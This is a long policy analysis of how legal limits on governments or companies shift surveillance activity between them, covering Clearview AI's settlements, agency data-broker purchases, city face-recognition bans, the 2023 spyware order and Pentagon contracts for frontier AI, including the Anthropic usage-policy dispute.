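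The exemption for government contractors covers those working for "a State agency or local unit of government" and doesn't mention federal agencies. On that wording, it could protect Clearview's work for a city police force, but the company would need another defence for its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

Clearview started in 2017, nine years after Illinois passed the Act, and signed up companies anyway. The Act began to restrict Clearview only when people sued in early 2020, so any before-and-after count should use that date as the dividing line.

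### Who used Clearview before the lawsuits

In February 2020 BuzzFeed News obtained Clearview's internal list of users. People at 2,228 organizations (police forces, other public bodies and companies) in 27 countries had run nearly 500,000 searches. More than 200 companies had accounts. Most users, public and private, were on free trials, which usually lasted 30 days. Most of the paying customers were state and local police forces.

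A few companies used the service heavily. Macy's, a department store chain, paid for it and ran more than 6,000 searches. Kohl's, another chain, ran more than 2,000. Bank of America staff ran more than 1,900, though the bank denied ever being a client. BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Says It Will No Longer Provide Facial Recognition To Private Companies* adds a security firm for celebrities and billionaires with over 3,600 searches and a loss-prevention consultancy with over 1,700. These five account for about 3% of all searches. If the other 200 or so companies averaged 100 searches each, which is a guess, the private share would be about 7%.

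Government use was already much larger than companies' use. New York City police officers had run more than 11,000 searches without a contract. ICE, which began a paid pilot in June 2019, had run more than 8,000. Staff at CBP, the border agency, had opened nearly 280 accounts and run almost 7,500 searches without paying. Ending the companies' access could therefore have raised government's share of use by only a few percentage points.

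CBP staff had far more Clearview accounts before the private ban than the 15 licences in the agency's 2026 contract. Most or all of those accounts were free, and the agency's first known orders date from 2025, so contract records alone would wrongly suggest that CBP took up Clearview after the ban.

### The promise of May 2020

The *New York Times* published an exposé of Clearview on 18 January 2020, and the first federal lawsuit followed four days later. Macy's ended its contract with the company that month. A plaintiff asked a federal court in Illinois to order Clearview to stop using Illinois residents' data. In May, Clearview argued that the order was unnecessary because it was cancelling the account of every customer outside government, and every account in Illinois, public or private.

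By August 2020 Clearview's lawyers were also using the promise to argue that the Act didn't apply to the company, because it had worked only as a law enforcement contractor since May, Biometric Update reported. They repeated the argument in March 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview wants U.S. judge to rethink her decision not to dismiss BIPA counts*. This is the best evidence in the case that a contractor exemption can draw a company towards the state, because Clearview was facing ruinous damages and claimed that serving only governments put it outside the law.

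Clearview may not have needed to give up its private customers. Under the Cornerstone ruling of April 2026, it could have kept them and still claimed protection for its work for Illinois agencies, while staying liable for its other work. But that case concerned a time clock, so the court had no reason to decide whether a company that copies billions of photographs for a database, then rents the database to hundreds of agencies, is "working for" any one of them when it does the copying.

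The promise was also voluntary, and Clearview considered going back on it. In a presentation to investors in December 2021, it suggested selling to gig-economy companies and using its technology to control entry to buildings. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company hadn't decided whether to offer commercial services and would tell the court if it did, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI ponders broader facial recognition service, free speech defense rejected*. So when Clearview settled with the ACLU five months later, it gave up a market it had still been considering entering.

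### What the 2022 settlement forbids and allows

The nationwide ban in the ACLU agreement covers government employees acting outside their official duties as well as private customers. Clearview also agreed to stop offering trial accounts to police officers without their employers' knowledge, according to ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric Privacy Law*. Such accounts had undermined police forces' own rules. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, suspended use of Clearview because they couldn't get the company to comply fully with an audit, but some officers kept using it through free trials.

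A second ban stops Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, from using the database for five years, until May 2027. The Act's contractor exemption might have allowed sales to these agencies, so here the settlement restricted the state more than the Act did.

This part of the settlement ended a lot of government use. More than 105 bodies in Illinois had used Clearview, most of them local police departments. The secretary of state's office had run nearly 9,000 searches, the Macon County sheriff nearly 2,000, the Naperville police nearly 1,700 and the Chicago police more than 1,500. Together they ran about 14,000 searches, slightly fewer than the roughly 15,000 run by the five heavy private users. Clearview had already promised in 2020 to close these accounts, and the settlement made that promise binding. Any estimate of the displacement ratio has to subtract this lost government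 use from whatever Clearview gained elsewhere.

The clause that protects Clearview's federal work covers federal offices in Illinois, as well as other states' agencies and their contractors. The Act's exemption doesn't mention federal contractors, so the clause gave the company protection that the statute had not clearly provided. But it binds only the groups that signed, and other people could still sue.

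The agreement let Clearview keep running the same searches on the same faces, provided that it ran them for governments. Its software converts each face into a facial vector, a set of numbers that it can compare with those of other faces. The company agreed to delete the vectors it had made before it stopped serving private customers, but it could make them again while it operated under an exemption to the Act. The plaintiffs accepted that it would do so or had done so already.

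### Has the law changed enough to end the ban?

The nationwide ban on serving private customers is permanent, but Clearview can ask the court to lift it if a "material amendment" to the Illinois Act or other law would otherwise let the company serve them. The plaintiffs can oppose the request.

Illinois amended the Act in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same person's face scan in the same way now owes damages once rather than for each scan, and people can sign the written release electronically. Both changes help companies, but neither lets a company search for a stranger who hasn't agreed. The state's published code still has the 2008 wording for the sections on consent and government contractors, so the 2024 amendment probably doesn't meet the test.

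Bills introduced in the Illinois General Assembly's 2025–26 session, such as *An Act concerning civil law*, would amend both of those sections. A new exception for security or theft prevention, like the one Texas adopted, would give Clearview a good argument for ending the ban. A federal law that overrode the Illinois Act might do the same, because the clause also covers federal changes.

### Federal contracts since 2020

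Clearview's federal sales were small for years. The table combines federal purchase records from FPDS's *Clearview Contracts* (2026) with the ICE deals in Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract* and more recent reports. It isn't a complete list.

| Date | Agency | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ICE, Dallas office | $224,000 |
| 2021 | ICE | $2.3 million over three years |
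| December 2021 | FBI | $18,000 |
| February 2024 to April 2025 | US Marshals Service | $95,000 in three instalments |
| June 2025 | CBP | $45,000 in two orders |
| September 2025 | ICE | Up to $9.2 million over four years |
| February 2026 | CBP | $225,000 for one year |
| September 2026 | Bureau of Indian Affairs | Notice seeking six accounts |

The 2025 ICE contract stands out partly because it could run for four years. ICE committed $3.75 million at the start, and the full $9.2 million depends on three optional extra years. The full amount averages $2.3 million a year, about three times the yearly rate of the 2021 deal. The Dallas contract was for identifying suspects in child exploitation cases, while the 2025 contract also covers assaults on law enforcement officers.

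Most recently, Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the federal agency that works with Native American tribes, was also using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases.

In early 2025 Clearview had about $16 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) and was not yet profitable. Known federal contracts up to then were worth less than $1 million a year. Even the 2025 ICE deal, at $2.3 million a year, equals only about 14% of that revenue. Private sales had ended, so most of the revenue presumably came from state and local police.

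### A payout that would grow with government sales

People whose photographs Clearview had copied brought other lawsuits, which the federal courts combined into one class action in Chicago. It covered almost anyone in the United States whose face appeared on the internet. In early 2025 the class was about to receive a 23% stake in the company, but an appeals court has since cancelled the deal.

The class got a stake in Clearview because the company had too little money to pay. Judge Coleman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described a start-up dependent on investors and on government contracts that "had dried up during the litigation". A large judgment would probably have bankrupted it. So the two sides agreed that the class would receive 23% of the company's value if Clearview sold itself or listed on a stock exchange. At the January 2024 valuation of $225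 million, that share was worth $51.75 million. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue from final approval in March 2025 up to September 2027.

If revenue had stayed at $16 million a year, the 17% option would have yielded about $7 million. If Clearview had tripled its revenue, as its new leaders planned, the option would have yielded about $21 million. With private customers gone, nearly all of that growth would have had to come from government. ICE's first $3.75 million could have added about $640,000 to the fund.

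Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that the Clearview settlement made class members endorse the activity they had sued over. *Injury Equity* (Schaack 2025), a law review article on such settlements, objected that they turn victims into shareholders. Attorneys general from 24 states and the District of Columbia also opposed the deal. They wanted the court to stop Clearview from using the class members' faces, or at least to let everyone in the country opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

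On 13 July 2026 the federal appeals court for the region threw out the approval for a different reason, the way the lawyers had divided the money. An Illinois resident would have received ten shares, a resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and anyone else one, but nobody from the one-share group had represented it in the talks. The ruling, Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, found nothing inherently wrong with paying victims through a stake or with leaving the company's practices alone. The case went back to the lower court, where the parties could again agree on a similar stake.

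The choice to keep Clearview in business mattered more for displacement. All eight original class representatives refused the deal. Their lawyers had suggested alternatives, including continuing the case until Clearview went bankrupt. That might have taken the product away from the police as well, unless somebody bought the database and continued the service. A law that exempts government can therefore still reduce government use if private claims are large enough to bankrupt the supplier.

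### What explains the move to government

Clearview could serve more police agencies without dropping private customers, because another login costs it almost nothing and it was already giving police logins away. It also had little private revenue to replace, since most of the companies were on free trials. It mainly lost the chance to build a commercial business later.

The restrictions could still have changed where Clearview looked for sales. In February 2022, Ton-That told Reuters (2022) that he would focus on closing deals with federal agencies that year. He said this before the ACLU settlement but well after the promise to drop private customers. In its investor presentation, Clearview forecast $6 million in federal revenue for 2022. The known contracts total far less, so the effort seems to have failed at first.

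The lawsuits may even have held government sales back, as Coleman's remark about contracts drying up suggests. Hal Lambert, an early investor who became joint chief executive in December 2024, also said the previous four years had been "very difficult on the federal side" and partly blamed the lawsuits. Lambert had a reason to blame the lawsuits rather than the product, but if he was right, the action against Clearview's private business at first reduced federal use, or at least delayed it.

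Politics explains the later rise better. Lambert had raised money for Donald Trump, and took the job soon after Trump won the presidential election. Clearview expected the new administration to be more receptive, and Lambert said the company was in talks with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE and CBP. ICE was also buying from many other companies. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *HSI* (2025), a running record of ICE's dealings with Clearview, lists a $30 million award to Palantir, a data-analysis company, in April 2025, and a press report that ICE was looking to spend more than $300 million on surveillance technology. Palantir's ICE business grew even though it was free to sell to private companies. One company is a weak comparison, but it suggests that ICE would have bought more from Clearview even without the restriction on private sales.

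A supporter of the displacement argument could reply that a company with thriving commercial sales might not have put a political fundraiser in charge. That is possible, but the private market had been closed for more than four years by then, and the election had just happened.

The evidence has a larger gap on local police. Clearview had its best year yet for growth in 2024, before the big ICE contract, so the growth probably came from state and local forces. It came after the private ban, but the customer counts don't show whether the ban caused it. Clearview claimed 3,100 customers in early 2022, many of them trial users. That is a small increase over the roughly 2,900 institutions on the leaked list, which included some that had never run a search. The increase looks large only when compared with the 2,228 that had run searches by February 2020.

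Because companies had run so few searches, a small increase in police use would also produce a high displacement ratio. If private users gave up 35,000 searches (the 7% guess), the ratio would be 1 if the ban caused 35,000 additional police searches. A researcher could use Clearview's logs to see how police use changed from year to year, but would also need figures from a rival that had kept its private customers to find the cause.

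### The private harm and the dependence on the state

The ACLU and its fellow plaintiffs regard the settlement as a major success, and on private use they have a strong case. Clearview's early users included companies and wealthy individuals, and the complaint that began the case listed celebrities among them (ACLU 2020). One of the plaintiffs, Mujeres Latinas en Acción, works with survivors of domestic violence. If a man had access to Clearview, or knew someone at a company that did, he could use one old photograph to find a former partner who had moved away and changed her name. The settlement cut off most of this private access. Hamilton notes that since 2022 at the latest, all of Clearview's customers have been government agencies and their contractors.

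The opposing worry is that the settlement made Clearview's survival depend on selling surveillance to the state. The company can now grow only by signing up more agencies, selling them more licences, or persuading lawmakers to reopen the private market, so it has a permanent reason to lobby against limits on police face search. The class settlement would have given millions of ordinary people a small financial reason to oppose those limits too.

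Clearview depends on the state, but the settlement is only partly responsible. Police forces were already most of its paying customers in 2020, and Ton-That was already describing the product as "strictly for law enforcement". The settlement restricted the private sales that could have made the company less dependent on the state. Even with more private customers, Clearview probably would not have sold less to the police. It might have lobbied less hard for police contracts, but it would also have had more money to improve the search engine that the police were using.

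Reopening the private market would be a poor remedy, because it would bring back the private harm without taking any licences from ICE. Lawmakers who object to police use can restrict it directly, as the EU did when it banned scraped face databases for both police and companies. The ACLU settlement did the same on a small scale by cutting off Illinois police until May 2027. After that, police forces in the state will be able to subscribe again, though businesses there, with few exceptions, will still be barred.

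## What happens when the state is bound and companies are not?

Clearview lost its private customers but kept its public ones. Lawmakers have also restricted public agencies while leaving companies free. If activity moves to whichever side has fewer rules, agencies under such limits should turn to companies for what they can no longer do themselves. They have done this on a large scale with personal data. With face searches, there are few known cases, and police have mostly turned to other police forces instead. A 2023 limit on federal use of spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone remotely, delayed one contract for almost eleven months.

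### Data that agencies can buy but not freely collect

Three American rules limit how agencies gather personal information. The Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to publish a notice describing the files they keep on people, and generally bars them from recording how someone uses their right to free speech. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 stops phone and internet companies from volunteering customer records to the government, with exceptions such as emergencies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company.

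These rules leave a gap for data brokers, companies that collect personal information and resell it. The 1986 law bars a phone company from giving customer records to an agency, but not from giving them to a private buyer, who can resell them to the agency. Brokers also collect data from phone apps, loyalty cards and public records, and the law doesn't cover most of it.

Government agencies were buying personal data from brokers long before smartphones. Hoofnagle (2003), in *Big Brother's Little Helpers*, described how the state compels people to disclose information for public records, and how companies then repackage it and supply it to the state. In Government Executive's *The Data Racket* (2005), Hoofnagle said that the Privacy Act was meant to prevent a federal "citizen data center", but that the broker ChoicePoint had built one and the government was buying from it. A federal audit,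 GAO's *Personal Information* (2006), found that four federal agencies planned to spend about $30 million on brokers' data in fiscal 2005, about 91% of it for law enforcement and counterterrorism.

ChoicePoint also served insurers and employers, so it would probably have built its files even without the Privacy Act. The Act may still explain why the government bought access to them instead of building its own database.

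The best evidence on how the rules affect agencies comes from ODNI (2022), a report that outside advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees 18 intelligence agencies. They found that the agencies' own guidelines favour buying. The CIA, for example, must use the least intrusive technique that will work, and its guidelines class anything on public sale as least intrusive. The advisers concluded that agencies are "essentially encouraged" to buy data they could get another way. They objected that a purchase covering millions of people can invade privacy more than secret collection aimed at one person. Officials also briefed them on how buying could reduce the cost and risk of clandestine work. So at least some purchases replace other kinds of collection.

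A warrant could not obviously have supplied the data in other purchases, because a warrant covers a particular person or place, while a broker may sell the movements of everyone in a city. Demand Progress (2026), a campaign group, argues that such purchases get around a 2015 ban on bulk collection. That would be evasion if agencies bought the data because they could no longer demand it. But phone apps had also created a new kind of data, which agencies would probably have wanted whatever the law said about older kinds. By selling phones, companies got billions of people to carry tracking devices, something the advisers say the government "would never have been permitted" to require.

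The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security began buying phone location data in 2017, the year before *Carpenter*, so the timing doesn't suggest that the ruling started such purchases. The ruling may still have made them more attractive. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it bought.

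That agency did limit itself by putting American phone locations in a separate database, which analysts could search only with approval from its lawyers, its oversight office and senior leaders. Analysts got permission five times in two and a half years. These limits seem to have kept use low, but the agency chose them and could drop them.

The FBI's record shows how much depends on such choices. In 2023 its director, Christopher Wray, told a Senate committee that the bureau was not then buying location data taken from phone advertising. According to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2026), his successor, Kash Patel, confirmed in early 2026 that it was buying Americans' location data. *Carpenter* was in force throughout, and Congress had not changed the law on purchases, so a new legal restriction can't explain the difference.

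No one knows how much data agencies buy in total. The advisers reported that earlier attempts to list the purchases from procurement records had failed, and told the agencies to start by finding out what they had. In response, ODNI (2024) set common standards for purchased data, including regular reviews and stricter requirements for sensitive data, but did not require a warrant.

Meanwhile, agencies have kept buying data. In September 2026 ICE awarded a surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters, one of the companies the advisers had listed as major brokers. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*, traces the work to a first contract six years earlier. AI is likely to increase demand for such data. The advisers noted that agencies could use the data to train AI models. Software can also search bulk records that no team of analysts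 would have time to read.

### Bills to require a warrant

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a court's permission to demand. The Senate voted down a similar amendment that month, and the bill never became law.

Its supporters have since tied the idea to the renewal of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets intelligence agencies make American companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages to and from Americans. The FBI can search the results for an American's messages without a warrant. Two reform bills, the Government Surveillance Reform Act and the SAFE Act, would address both these searches and data purchases from brokers, according to POGO's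 *FISA reform needs to happen now*. Congress could require a warrant for one and not the other. In 2024 a House vote on a warrant for Section 702 searches failed on a 212–212 tie.

The title of one section in the U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) describes a ban on purchases by "Federal law enforcement", but the summary from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, a sponsor, describes a ban on warrantless purchases by the whole federal government. If a final law covered only law enforcement, intelligence agencies could keep buying and might pass on what they found.

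Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but an existing court approval allows collection to continue until 17 March 2027. The lapse doesn't affect purchases from data brokers. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes over. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, warned that "a very different 702" would emerge if members waited until 2027. On 20 November, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) described the fight over a warrant as still open, and for now a federal agency can buy brokers' data without one.

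Section 702 also shows that rules on the state can reduce what it does. The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Much of the fall probably came from the bureau's internal approval procedures themselves, rather than from Congress writing them into law in 2024. Some agents may have searched purchased data instead, but this can't be checked because there is no public count of those searches.

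Banning agencies from buying data without a warrant would show how much of the buying is done to avoid the courts. If agencies then requested nearly as many warrants as they had made purchases, they had mostly been avoiding the courts. If they requested few, they had mostly been buying data that they wouldn't have sought, or couldn't have obtained, any other way.

### City bans on police face recognition

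San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition, in an ordinance that took effect in July 2019, according to MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in*. The ordinance also bars departments from using information that someone else obtained with the technology, unless they received it without asking for it. The ban did not affect shops and other private users in the city.

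When the ban passed, MIT Technology Review noted that the police there weren't using face recognition. There was therefore little existing use for the ban to push elsewhere, though it may have prevented future use.

MacMillan (2024) examined police documents for the *Washington Post* and found that officers in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, had repeatedly asked other forces to run photos of suspects through facial recognition. FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* reports that San Francisco police did so five times from 2019, without getting a match, and Austin police at least 13 times from 2020. The San Francisco requests went to police in neighbouring Daly City and to a regional intelligence centre.

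These numbers are small compared with how often police search when they have the software themselves. Police in Naperville, Illinois, a much smaller city than Austin, ran nearly 1,700 searches on Clearview before they lost access in 2020. If Austin's police would have run as many without a ban, the 13 known requests replaced less than 1% of them. The comparison is rough because Naperville officers may have run some of their searches to try out a free product. But even if Austin's police would have run only 130 searches, the known requests replaced a tenth of them.

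The number of requests could be higher, since an officer can ask a friend at another force without leaving a record. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said "police are using it but not saying they are using it", according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. A ban gives officers a reason to hide a search they would otherwise have logged. If they build the case on other evidence, the defendant may never learn how the police identified them.

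Some police forces read their facial recognition bans as allowing them to use matches from outside sources. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reports on three Massachusetts cities. A spokesman for the Easthampton police said they could use a match from another police agency as evidence, but not one from a business. Northampton's police chief said his force could accept both. In Boston, an aide to the councillor who wrote the ban confirmed that police might get access through other agencies. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed with the Northampton reading, saying the city's law has no such exceptions. The officials' statements don't show how often police used matches from outside sources.

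Portland, Oregon, went further in 2020. One ordinance bars city departments from using face recognition, and another, in force since January 2021, bars most private use in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. A Portland shop therefore can't use face recognition to identify a customer for the police, as Northampton's chief would have allowed. But the city has no power over federal agencies or the next town's police, so the route that Austin's officers used remains open. It is hard to tell how much private use the second ordinance stopped, because nobody had counted the businesses using the technology beforehand.

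### When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling to police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies restricted sales of face recognition, though no law required it. IBM told Congress that it would no longer sell general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using its face-search service, Rekognition, for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law governing it.

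Few police departments needed a new supplier. Microsoft said it wasn't selling face recognition to American police anyway, and Amazon had few known police customers. Specialist companies such as NEC, Idemia and DataWorks Plus already supplied many forces, and Clearview was signing up more. A police department that had been considering Amazon could buy from one of them instead.

The refusals may have mattered more over time, by keeping three companies with large research budgets out of a market where they could have lowered prices. Even that is uncertain, because IBM won a contract in 2023 to build a biometric system for the British government that included face matching. Anthropic's refusal to accept the military's terms for its AI models is a harder test of the same idea, because the military was already using the product.

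### Spyware and the 2023 order

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, makes it a crime to break into someone else's phone or computer, but it exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective and intelligence work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. An agency can therefore use spyware on someone's phone if it has a warrant or other legal authority, while a jealous husband or a rival company can't. Like the 1968 ban on eavesdropping devices, the law leaves governments as the lawful customers. Several leading spyware companies say they sell only to governments.

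In March 2023 President Biden signed an executive order barring federal agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by a foreign government. The White House said at the time that spyware had targeted, or was suspected of targeting, at least 50 American officials abroad. The order doesn't cover state or city police, and federal agencies can still use products they judge safe. An agency's head can also waive the ban for up to a year in extraordinary circumstances.

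The order's main public test has been Graphite, spyware made by Paragon, a company founded in Israel. ICE signed a $2 million contract for it in September 2024 (Shaw 2026, *Sen Peters Demands Answers on ICE's $2 Million Graphite Purchase*). The following month, ICE told Paragon to stop work while officials reviewed whether the deal complied with the order. ICE lifted the hold on 30 August 2025, under President Trump, and the Immigration Policy Tracking Project dates the agency's access to the spyware to that day.

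Trump did not revoke the order when he revoked other Biden orders on his first day, and it was still in force when ICE lifted the hold. The same order that delayed the contract under Biden therefore didn't stop it under Trump. In between, an American investment firm bought Paragon, which may have eased concerns about foreign control. But the order lets the agency that wants the product judge the risk, so a change in the agency's leadership can matter as much as a change in the facts. In July 2026 Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, was still asking ICE to explain the purchase, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* (2026). He also asked whether ICE had used the product inside the United States.

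ICE has meanwhile committed far more money to phone-hacking tools that the order does not cover. Neal (2026), in *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech*, found that it had set aside $96 million over five years for tools from Cellebrite, another Israeli company, compared with $35.5 million in a 2019 deal. These tools extract data from a device that agents have in hand, while the order covers only remote access. Growth in ICE's surveillance spending explains the increase better than a switch from a restricted product to an unrestricted one. The increase of about $60 million is thirty times the value of the Paragon contract, and ICE was also buying more from Clearview and Palantir.

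The order did nothing to shrink the industry that sells these tools. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Quintin (2026) argues in *ICE Is Going on a Surveillance Shopping Spree* that the industry will be "an irresistible tool for anti-democratic forces" as long as it exists. On that view, limits on buyers last only as long as the buyers want to keep them. The Paragon contract is consistent with this, but it is only one purchase.

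### When someone else can do the work

Whether a limit on the state reduces an activity or moves it depends largely on how easily someone else can do the work and hand over the result. Data brokers already hold the records and want to sell them, so an agency needs only a budget. Limits on official collection therefore led agencies to buy some of the data instead, and made the extent of collection so hard to track that the intelligence agencies couldn't list what they had bought. A police officer in a city that bans face searches has to ask another force for a favour each time, so the bans probably prevented many more searches than they moved, although some of the moved searches became harder to detect. No company could lawfully hack phones for ICE while its contract was on hold, so the 2023 order probably reduced use until ICE changed its mind.

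An agency that is barred from collecting certain data can often buy it from a company, but a shop that is barred from running face searches can't buy them from the police. Activity therefore shifts more easily to companies when only the state is restricted than to the state when only companies are. When it shifts to companies, the state still ends up with the information. Lawmakers who want to limit the state have to restrict what it may buy or accept from others, as San Francisco tried to do, or stop companies from building the product.

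## Is regulation or demand bringing advanced AI into defence contracts?

Military demand explains most of the recent defence contracts for frontier AI. American defence agencies were using frontier AI by 2024, before the first US state law on it took effect and while its makers could sell to almost anyone. Europe has stricter civilian rules and is also investing more in defence AI, but the war in Ukraine is enough to explain that investment. The biggest American dispute arose from a company's own rules. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the military use the model for two purposes, and the Pentagon moved the work to other suppliers.

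### How the Pentagon buys frontier AI

The federal government paid to develop many older military technologies, but companies have developed most AI with private money and mainly for civilian customers. The Pentagon therefore has to attract suppliers that could do without its business. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), Bowne, a lawyer in the US military, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and concluded that they found the Pentagon attractive as a customer despite the way it buys.

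Defence agencies traditionally buy through contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The agency typically fixes its requirements at the start, and the supplier has to follow many rules that don't exist in commercial sales. The alternative is an "other transaction", an agreement exempt from most of those rules. The two sides can negotiate who owns the resulting software. They can also try a first version and then change the plan, which is how companies develop AI. Bowne found that AI companies prefer flexible agreements like these and want a quick decision.

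In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. CDAO (2025) called this a "commercial-first approach" and said the companies would develop AI that carries out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's agreement, an "other transaction" for prototypes that dates from June, covers both office work and combat.

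A frontier model can also reach the military when its maker has no contract with the Pentagon. Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven, a Palantir toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Civilian purchasing is another route. The GSA, which buys for the whole federal government, has agreed a deal that gives agencies discounted access to ChatGPT for more than two years. A count of contracts in a developer's own name would miss Claude's use through Maven, just as contract records missed the free Clearview accounts at CBP.

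### Ceilings and committed money

A contract's ceiling is the most the agency may pay under it. The ceilings on the four 2025 contracts add up to $800 million, but the Pentagon never promised to spend that much. An agency commits money only when it "obligates" the funds, which means legally setting them aside for that supplier.

| Agreement | Headline sum | Money known to be committed |
|---|---|---|
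| OpenAI, Pentagon prototypes, June 2025 | Up to $200 million | $1,999,998 at the start |
| Anthropic, Google and xAI, July 2025 | Up to $200 million each | Not in the announcement |
| OpenAI, US Cyber Command, October 2025 | Up to $3.5 million | $3.5 million |
| Eight companies, classified networks, May 2026 | Not announced | Not announced |

According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, the Pentagon initially committed 1% of the $200 million ceiling on its OpenAI agreement. Cyber Command's little-noticed agreement for training on an AI platform had a ceiling of less than $4 million but started with more committed money. The Pentagon may have added money to the OpenAI agreement later. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the OpenAI agreement was due to finish in July 2026, whereas many of the Pentagon's big technology contracts spread their headline sums over several years, sometimes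 a decade.

Even the full $800 million would be small for the Pentagon. Its leaders were seeking $961.6 billion in 2026, including $33.7 billion for science, technology and autonomous systems, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). If the four companies received their full ceilings in a single year, the total would equal about 2.4% of that $33.7 billion. The awards are better evidence of what the Pentagon wanted than of how much AI it was using.

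### The two limits that Anthropic kept

Anthropic had a close relationship with the American security services before the dispute. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic also held a Top Secret clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting.

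An AI company's usage policy sets out what customers may not do with its models. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two.

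Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the limits on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough and that mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, Anthropic was concerned that AI makes things possible that existing law wasn't written to address, so a use could be lawful and still amount to mass surveillance. For example, the government could buy Americans' location records from brokers without a warrant and have Claude search them.

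The Pentagon held that the law already limits the military and that a supplier should not add its own limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also objected on practical grounds, saying the company's leaders had told officials in December that they would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to either limit. A commander might reasonably refuse to depend on such a call. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

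Suspicion grew after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about how the operation used Anthropic's technology. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the technology's use in the operation.

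### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats rest on opposite views of Anthropic, as a security risk and as essential to national security.

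Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei comments on a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The Pentagon then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

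### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August Judge Lin, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The law before her concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. She found that Anthropic didn't fit that definition, that the government had punished the company for criticising official views, and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first.

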